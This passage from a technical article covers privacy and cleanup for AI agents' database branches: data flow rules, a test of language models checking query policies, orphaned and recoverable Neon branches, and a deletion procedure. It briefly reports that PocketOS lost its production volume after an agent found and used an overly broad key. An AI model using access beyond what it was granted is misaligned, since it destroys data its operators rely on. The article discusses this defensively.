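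### Restricting where data may go

Masking doesn't help when the agent needs the real values. An agent that handles delivery complaints has to read addresses, and a database grant can't control what happens to the addresses after that. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) proposes rules for how a query may combine records and where the results may go. Ang and colleagues treat these rules as the counterpart to branching, which protects the database's state but not the privacy of its contents.

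Their example is the tax agent, which copies credit card receipts into a table of business expenses. It may read every receipt, but it may deduct no more than half of a meal:

```text
SOURCE Receipts SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5 OR Receipts.category != 'Meal'
```

To enforce this, the system has to know which receipt each expense came from. Database researchers call this information *provenance* and write it as algebra. If a total combines customer *c* with two orders, *o*₁ and *o*₂, its provenance is *c*·*o*₁ + *c*·*o*₂. Adding up the orders first may be faster, and gives *c*·(*o*₁ + *o*₂). The total is the same, but the first expression refers to records four times and the second only three, so a rule that counted these references could allow a query on one run and reject it on the next. Summers therefore applies rules to the expanded list of combinations, here (*c*,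 *o*₁) and (*c*, *o*₂), which is the same for both expressions.

Recording full provenance can slow a query by between 20% and a factor of 10,000. Summers's program, Passant, avoids this by rewriting each query to include the check. Summers reports almost no slowdown on five database systems, including PostgreSQL. The shop could set such a rule, requiring every line of a report to combine at least three customers. The rule would usually allow a report of spending per postcode but would block Maria's own record.

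The more common approach is to ask a language model whether a query obeys the rules. Ang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 13 queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. The policies were trivial, such as a maximum average quantity of 30, and each model received the query, the policy and the first 100 rows of the result. Checks took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds, and the F1 score was only 0.4 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If both shares were 0.4, the models missed 60% of violations, and the same percentage of their alarms were false.

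The models did poorly, but the test was unfair to them because an average can depend on thousands of rows, and nobody can compute it reliably from only the first 100 rows of a query's result. A model that could run its own query would probably have done much better. The experiment is good evidence that arithmetic rules belong in code, but it is weak evidence of how well models judge policies that require interpretation, such as whether a note contains medical details.

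Data Flow Control has a large gap because Passant checks one query at a time. Suppose the agent asks for the total spending of all forty customers in Maria's postcode and gets $12,400. It then asks for the same total without Maria and gets $12,150. Both totals combine far more than three customers, but the difference reveals that Maria spent $250. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) had already identified such sequences as an open problem. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends the method from single queries to an agent's actions and adds a response that explains the violation so the agent can try again. Tracking a result also gets harder once the agent has copied it into a Python program or a prompt, where the database can't monitor it. Passant also doesn't yet cover queries that involve negation, such as a search for customers who have never placed an order.

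### Branches that nobody deletes

Every branch with real rows is a risk for as long as it exists, and an agent that crashes before the cleanup leaves its branch behind. If the shop runs 200 agent tasks a day and 2% crash this way, it gains four orphaned branches a day, or 120 a month.

An expiry date prevents most of this. In Neon's web console, a new branch expires after one day unless the user changes the setting. An agent's software normally creates branches through the API or the command line, though, and Neon's *Branch expiration* states that those branches have no default expiry. The software has to set a date itself, at most 30 days ahead. Resetting a branch restarts the countdown, so a branch with a one-day limit never expires if a script resets it every night.

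The masked parent can't have an expiry date, because Neon doesn't allow an expiring branch to have children. Somebody has to delete the old masked parent by hand, after deleting its children. Any branch with descendants has to be deleted in the same order, so a cleanup program must start with the last branch in the chain. Some chains on Lakebase are more than 500 branches long, so clearing one takes hundreds of deletions.

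Idle branches are easy to overlook because they cost little. Their rows remain after Neon shuts down the compute, and anyone with the password can restart the compute by connecting. Neon's list of branches shows who created each one and when its compute was last active, so an administrator can use it to find branches that were probably abandoned. But if all the agents share one account, the list won't show which task a branch belonged to.

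Old branches can also preserve data that the shop has deleted. Suppose an agent crashes on April 3 and leaves a branch behind. On April 10, Maria asks the shop to delete her account, and the shop removes her row from production. The old branch still contains her row, as do any branches created from it. Neon warns that old branches retain data and add to the storage bill as they age.

Even without a branch, the row survives for a while in the change history that Neon uses to restore databases. Neon's *History window* lists limits of 6 hours on the free plan, 7 days on the Launch plan and 30 days on the Scale plan, with a default of one day on the paid plans. One setting covers all branches in a project. A shop that keeps 30 days of history to recover from an unfiltered UPDATE also keeps Maria's deleted record for 30 days.

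### Deleted branches that can come back

When a program deletes a branch, its entry in the list disappears first. According to Neon's *Delete branch*, the API returns a success response before it removes the branch from storage. It also returns a success code, 204, if the branch doesn't exist, so a cleanup script with a mistyped identifier can appear to work.

On accounts with Neon's preview feature for branch recovery, users can also recover a deleted branch for seven days. According to Neon's *Recover a deleted branch*, the old connection details still work after recovery, and a branch that had an expiry date comes back without one. A branch containing real customer data could therefore return with no expiry date and a working password that is still in an agent's log. However, Neon's pages on managing branches and on expiry still describe deletion as permanent. The `hard_delete` option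 skips the recovery period, although one of Neon's reference pages for the delete command doesn't list it.

Larger deletions have similar recovery periods. According to Neon's *Project recovery, 100 Free plan projects, and MCP quick setup* (2025), users have seven days to recover a deleted project with all its branches. Replit (2025) also keeps deleted Neon databases for seven days. According to *Delete a database branch*, Supabase, another PostgreSQL host, deletes branches immediately by default, with an optional one-hour delay where soft deletion is enabled.

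A recovery period lets the shop restore a branch that an agent deleted by mistake, but it also delays the removal of personal data. The shop can keep the recovery period for masked branches. For unmasked branches, immediate deletion is better, provided that only the cleanup program has a key that allows it. PocketOS lost its production volume because an agent found a key whose permissions were too broad.

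Dolt separates a branch's name from its data even more clearly, because a deleted branch's history stays in storage until garbage collection removes whatever no other branch refers to. If the shop has already merged the branch into production, production's history still refers to the versions the agent wrote, and ordinary garbage collection keeps them. Ang and colleagues point out that reclaiming storage aggressively can conflict with flexible merging and comparison, which require the old versions.

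### A cleanup procedure

On Neon, the shop could handle each agent's branch as follows:

1. **Record the owner.** Before creating the branch, the software writes its purpose, expiry date, parent and responsible person in a list outside the branch. The owner should be a person, because a crashed agent can't answer questions.
2. **Create it with limits.** The software sets the expiry date in the same request, uses the masked parent where possible, and gives the agent a password that works nowhere else.
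3. **Revoke access.** When the task ends, the software blocks the agent's role on the branch and closes its open sessions, because blocking a role doesn't disconnect it:

```sql
ALTER ROLE branch_agent NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE usename = 'branch_agent';
```

4. **Delete the branch.** The software deletes any children first. If the branch contained real customers, it uses `hard_delete`.
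5. **Check the deletion.** The software lists the project's branches again, including deleted ones, and looks for the branch's identifier. If Neon still offers a recovery, the list includes the date when that offer ends, and the software checks again after that date.
6. **Check the storage.** An administrator compares the project's storage before and after. Deleting a branch of a 100 GB database may free only a few megabytes, because the branch shared the rest with its parent. The figure should fall by roughly what the agent changed, plus any old data that only this branch still needed.
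7. **Clean the logs.** The software deletes or redacts the saved conversations and checkpoints, where Maria's address may still appear. The company that runs the model may have its own copy, which the shop can't delete through the database.

Crashes can interrupt this procedure too, so a separate program should compare the list of owners with the actual branches every day. It can delete any branch that is past its date and alert a person about any that isn't on the list. Revoking access before deletion matters most for these branches, because the agent's old password then won't work if somebody later recovers one.
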